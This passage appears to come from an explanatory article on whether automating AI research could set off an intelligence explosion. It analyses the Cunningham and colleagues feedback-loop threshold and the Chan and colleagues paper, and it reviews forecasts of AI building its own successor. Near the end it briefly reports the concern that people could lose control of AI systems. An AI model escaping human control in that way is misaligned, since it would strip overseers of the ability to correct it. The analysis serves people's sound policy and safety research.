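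The next table changes one input at a time. The percentages are logarithmic, so that 16 gains of 8.7% multiply to exactly 4.

| Change | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift is eightfold, as if lines of code measured output | 15% | 13% | 0.84 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |
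| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows 4.5-fold a year | 21% | 9% | 0.41 |

With a fourfold uplift, the loop passes the threshold if efficiency is growing more than about sevenfold a year, and several of the estimates described earlier are above that. It also passes if all the uplift came with the latest nine points or fewer. Something like that may have happened, since Anthropic's code output rose most steeply in 2026 and OpenAI's agents overtook its people only in June. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

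Both cases rely on the fourfold figure, however. If the true uplift is twofold, neither change is enough on its own. Research effort is also probably growing faster than threefold a year now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If running coding agents made up 5% of research spending and grew at that rate, while people and experiments still grew threefold a year, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year, as in the last row of the table.

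Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without surveys. Older estimates of how well inference can replace training imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI, which no company has published, gives the gain in total research effort. If that share is 10%, each point adds 1.5–3%, far below the estimate from the survey. Even if a point is worth 30% more AI labour, companies would have to spend over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold.

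This method assumes that companies already spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, which is unlikely while their use of agents is changing so fast. Still, the gap between 9% and 3% shows how uncertain this number is. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

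### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts". Progress would accelerate while the parts that AI can improve still matter, then slow as the other parts come to dominate.

In the earlier example, training has two parts and AI can improve only one of them. When the two use equal amounts of compute, a 1% improvement in that part raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that part is four times as efficient as the other, a further 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.2%, and at nine times by 0.1%. If the loop's strength is proportional to this effect and starts at 1.1, it falls to 0.44 when the improved part is four times as efficient, so the acceleration ends long before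 AI runs out of improvements to make.

A part can also be close to its limit. For example, if a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up is a good example of easily checked work, because a computer can time the code and run the checks in moments. System cards show the same unevenness, with models generally beating people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solving few of the complex debugging problems.

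Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for an acceleration to spread from narrow capabilities to broad ones. Suppose the loop that improves algorithms has a total strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less effective at improving broad capabilities. The relevant sum for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Progress in algorithms accelerates, while broad capabilities keep improving but more and more slowly.

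They consider a narrow acceleration of this kind more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be easy to misread, because the benchmarks researchers use to track AI progress mostly cover work that is easy to check.

### Not yet at the threshold, but approaching it

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* took a firmer position. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, together with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is looser than Cunningham and colleagues' mathematical definition, and a growth spurt could satisfy it.

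Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that take people months. They calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

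Their case that this would speed up progress relies mainly on the returns to software research, *r*, for which they use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck arose, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The assumption that no other bottleneck would arise is the weaker one. If experiments need as much compute as some of the estimates described earlier imply, *r* would have to exceed 2 or 3 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

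Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence on compute mixed. They know of no data on which hard-to-automate tasks will remain or how much those tasks will slow research. They add that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, although AI research can generate much of its own data by testing changes and observing the results. The evidence is therefore consistent with an intelligence explosion but does not show that one is likely.

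They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a second, independent estimate. The figures on agent use give good support to the claim that the loop is getting stronger, but the estimate of how close it is to the threshold depends on the same survey answers and the same uncertain growth in efficiency.

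Forecasts differ just as widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That would be full automation, which doesn't by itself imply a lasting acceleration. The METR forecasts also predate most of the growth in agent use.

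Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare now, despite incomplete evidence, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They fear that society would have too little time to adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever led the process could escape the usual checks on power. They want governments to plan for the effects of automated research and develop ways to slow or limit it if it becomes dangerous. They also want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers, figures that Cunningham and colleagues lacked.
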